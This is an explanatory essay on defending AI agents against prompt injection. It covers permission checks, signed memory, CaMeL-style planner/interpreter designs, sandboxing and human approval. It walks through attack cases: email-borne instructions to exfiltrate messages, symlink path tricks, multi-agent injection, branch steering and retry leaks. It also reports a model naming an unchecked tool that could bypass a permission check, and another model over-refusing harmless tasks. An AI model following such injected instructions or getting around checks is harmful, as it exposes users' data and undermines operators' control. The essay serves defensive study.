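Refusals, classifiers and monitors can stop only the attacks they detect. Other defences put fixed limits on what the agent can do, and these limits still apply when the model is following the attacker's instructions and no classifier or monitor has detected it.

### One tool call at a permission check

Suppose hidden instructions in an email get an assistant to write a tool call that would forward the user's private messages to an outside address. A permission check between the model and the mail program lets the assistant send mail only to company addresses and addresses the user has typed in this session. The attacker's address is neither, so the software returns an error and sends nothing.

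The check works from the tool's name, its inputs, the user's identity and the administrator's settings. It never reads the payload. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that the model's next tool call is $a$, and let $R(a)$ be 1 if the rule allows that call and 0 if it doesn't. If $H$ is the set of harmful calls, the probability that the next call does harm is

$$\sum_{a\in H} P(a)\,R(a)$$

Rewording the payload can change $P(a)$ a great deal but doesn't affect $R(a)$, so a forbidden call fails no matter how many times the attacker tries. To succeed, the attacker needs a harmful call that the rule allows.

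This holds only if every route to the mail program passes through the check, and if the check and the mail program interpret the call the same way.

### A sandbox test of external enforcement

Leong, whose study also included the 900-query attack on Claude Sonnet 5, tested two such checks with that model, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first required every record in the agent's stored memory to have a valid signature, made with a secret key, before the model could see it. The second covered deletions: the software issued an expiring token for a particular folder, kept it hidden from the model, and compared it with the path in the model's tool call. After a denial, the model could try again within a limit of three calls. The agents worked on real folders, and Leong compared the files before and after each trial.

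| Situation | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record | 750 | All rejected before reaching the model |
| Signed record asks for a deletion, no token issued | 150 | 123 attempts, none carried out |
| Signed record asks for a deletion outside the token's folder | 108 | 83 attempts outside the folder, none carried out |
| Signed record asks for a deletion inside the token's folder | 42 | Deletion carried out in 31 trials |
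| Owner-approved deletion inside the token's folder | 150 | Deletion carried out in 120 trials |

The zeros show that the software applied its rules correctly. They don't measure how well it would resist a determined attacker, because nobody revised the attacks in response to the checks.

In 34 of the 83 attempts, the path appeared to lie inside the permitted folder but led elsewhere through a symbolic link, a kind of file-system shortcut. The check blocked these attempts because it followed the link before deciding. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34, and the agents would have deleted something outside the folder in 28 of 36 trials.

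The 31 harmful deletions inside the folder broke no rule, because the token covered the folder and the signature was genuine. A trusted program had signed text that came from an attacker, and a signature shows who signed a record but not whether its contents should be followed. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning a component with real authority that someone else tricks into misusing it.

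The 30 failed legitimate deletions were mostly due to a 500-token limit on each reply, which often cut Claude off. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the agents carried out 144 of the 150 legitimate deletions, but also 36 of the 42 harmful ones. A trial counted as a success once the agent had made any authorised deletion, even if it did not finish the cleanup.

Leong calls the system a prototype and did not test stolen keys, leaked tokens or simultaneous requests. Signing memory records does not protect against false instructions in tool results, which need a separate check. In three calls, Gemini named a code-execution tool that the permission check did not cover. The sandbox ran nothing, but in a real product such a tool could let an agent get around the check.

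### Keeping instructions and data apart

A permission check can apply better rules if the software records where each piece of data came from. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, which records these sources and keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models in separate roles.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with the task of finding Bob's email address in a team channel and sending him a reminder about a meeting. The first model, the planner, receives the user's request but none of the channel's messages. It writes a program to read the channel, extract the address and send the reminder. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the messages to a quarantined model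 that has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter stores that value without showing it to the planner.

A hidden instruction in the channel can still manipulate the quarantined model's output. But an instruction to delete all the files fails, because the program has no step that deletes files and the quarantined model cannot add one.

The attacker could instead make the quarantined model return a false address for Bob. CaMeL's second layer is meant to catch this. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, and anything calculated from that value inherits the labels. A policy checks the labels before each tool call and allows or denies the call. For example, one policy lets an agent change a password only if the new password came from the user. A similar policy for messages would reject the false address because it came from the channel.

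Bob's real address also came from the channel, so the policy would block the legitimate task too. Whoever runs the agent has to accept this, relax the policy or ask the user to confirm the address.

### What CaMeL guarantees

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as restricting the agent to a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a new branch. The guarantee does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so rewording the payload cannot defeat it.

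The guarantee holds only if the user's request, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the results of any tools the designer has marked as trusted are in fact trustworthy. The interpreter must also track data correctly, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps in how CaMeL does this. One gap arises when a plan changes a value only under a certain condition, such as a high account balance. Leaving the value unchanged also reveals something about the balance, but CaMeL does not then mark the value as secret.

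The other gap is that repeated attempts can leak secret data even when the policy is sound. Whether a policy blocks a plan can depend on that data, so each block or success may reveal one bit. CaMeL runs inside an ordinary loop that retries failed plans, and its data tracking does not cover that loop. Over enough runs, an adaptive attacker could recover a whole secret. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs about how information flows through it. On a set of simulated banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

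CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to read a database and another to email a summary. Each ran CaMeL separately. The coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the sending agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. An attacker's text in the database therefore became a trusted command, and the sending agent emailed the data to an outside address. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool results.

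They tested both versions on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 949 attacked runs per model. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed in advance, so these rates are little guide to how often adaptive attackers would succeed. The argument for multi-CaMeL rests on its design, and the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

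Attackers can also exploit choices already in the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type in a graphical interface. The planner cannot see the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear there, such as a cookie notice that the agent should close. The agent may then click a malicious advertisement that imitates a cookie notice, which takes it to the attacker's website even though it has followed its plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and their attacks got past both of the extra checks they tried. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same tool call, a click, may close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

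### How many ordinary tasks are lost

An ordinary agent can read a tool's result and then decide what to do next, whereas CaMeL's planner has to plan for every possibility before it has seen any data. The table shows how often five models completed harmless tasks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, and how often attacks succeeded without CaMeL.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
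|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like a security test, and this partly explains its low figures. On the 45 tasks unaffected by refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

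The two newer models lost far fewer completed tasks than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that better planners cope better with the restriction. But they also had the least to gain from it on this test. With GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by about 21 percentage points, even though none of the attacks worked without it. Whether the added protection is worth that loss depends on how likely the agent is to face stronger attacks than those in the benchmark, and on how much damage one successful attack would do. In a second set of tests, on managing industrial equipment, the reduction was only 8 points for GPT-5.5 and about 20 for Fable 5.

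None of those tests used CaMeL's data policies, which block additional tasks. Garby and colleagues report that switching the policies on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies switched on, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97 harmless tasks. At least 17 of the other tasks failed because a policy blocked them, even though there was no attack. The remaining failures may have had nothing to do with CaMeL, since the study had no unprotected run for comparison.

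Foerster and colleagues say that their graphical-interface version of CaMeL keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With CaMeL, the model completed 28% of them in one attempt and 57% in at least one of five. To benefit from five attempts, someone would have to identify the one that worked, and on a real computer the failed attempts might already have changed something.

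### Least privilege and isolated workspaces

A simpler way to limit the damage is to give an agent only the access its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read messages but not send them. If it has no tool for sending, an attacker cannot use one, and nobody has to write a rule about which addresses it may send to. The folder tokens in Leong's test apply the same principle to deletions.

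An isolated workspace, or sandbox, restricts the environment an agent runs in. For instance, the operating system may give the agent access to one folder and no network connection, and every command the agent runs has the same limits. Wiz found that default workspace limits foiled almost a quarter of the Nx malware's interactions with Gemini.

These restrictions need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Isolation also often removes things that agents need. A coding agent needs a network connection to download a library, but it can use the same connection to send files away. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system permits outgoing mail, a hijacked agent can put sensitive data into a plausible message. Checking the origin of the data as well as the type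 of action would stop some of these messages, but would also interfere with ordinary tasks, as described above.

Permission rules are hardest to write for agents that work through a command line. Such an agent reads files, installs programs and contacts servers through one tool, so a rule based on the tool's name can only allow all of these or none. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried two stricter checks that broke each command into parts. One borrowed CaMeL's idea of fixing the permitted data flows in advance. The other adapted Progent, a least-privilege system, to allow only operations the task seemed to need.

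Neither check clearly reduced attack success for any of the five models tested. With the Progent version, the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. It also cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed from 54.0% to 17.0%, and the share that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed from 71.5% to 25.5%.

The result suggests caution in adapting these designs to free-form commands, but it doesn't show that the original designs fail. Nguyen and colleagues left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, and they limit their conclusion to their own versions. A language model judged whether each agent had been compromised and was told to count any sign that the agent was following the attacker, so some of the successes may have been attempts that the permission check stopped. Leong measured whether the files changed or the data left, which matters more for a permission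 check.

Rules that check one call at a time also miss steps taken in the wrong order. A security team may require a manager's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, but the disconnection command doesn't show whether the manager approved. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check the planner's whole program before any of it runs. Their check caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had written the seven rules in the test to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows what the extension adds but doesn't measure how often real plans go wrong.

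### Asking a person first

Some decisions, such as whether a payment to a new supplier is genuine, are too specific for a fixed rule. For these, the software can pause and ask the user to approve the tool call. The request should show the actual address, amount or path, because a hijacked model may describe its action misleadingly.

Frequent permission requests make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The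 testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose.

Many users also stop approval requests from appearing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

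Anthropic published these figures to explain why a classifier would replace most of the requests. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. However, it can only block actions it recognises as dangerous, so an attacker may be able to find one that it misses. Even after improvements, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety testing company, had inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

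Users may pay more attention if an agent asks for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may have rejected many of those plans as unsuitable rather than dangerous. CaMeL writes a complete plan before it runs any tool, so a user could review it once, at the start. That would be practical for the three-step reminder to Bob, but the graphical-interface plans in the tests by Foerster and colleagues averaged 213 lines of code, which few users would read.

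### When the user is the attacker

All of these defences give the user some authority, which is a problem if the user is the one attempting the jailbreak. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so its planner will write a program for a harmful request unless the model refuses. A permission check will pass because the user is entitled to use the tool, and an approval request will go to the person who wanted the action. Users can often switch off the checks on their own computers, and so can malware running under their accounts.

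Limits on an agent still help against a malicious user if someone else sets them. An employer can run the permission check on a server that employees cannot change, give the agent no more access than the employee already has, and require a second person to approve large payments. A malicious employee can then use the agent to work faster, but not to gain new access.

Distrusting every user is not practical either. In another of Leong's tests, the strictest configuration cut attack success from 18.5% to 0.0%, but it also blocked every legitimate privileged action requested by a user or a tool.

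Permission checks protect the systems that the agent's operator controls. If someone asks an agent to write malicious software in an empty folder on their own machine, the checks may allow every tool call. The harm comes later, when that person uses the software against somebody else. Limits on the agent's tools can't prevent that, so the provider still has to rely on the model's refusal, classifiers and monitoring.
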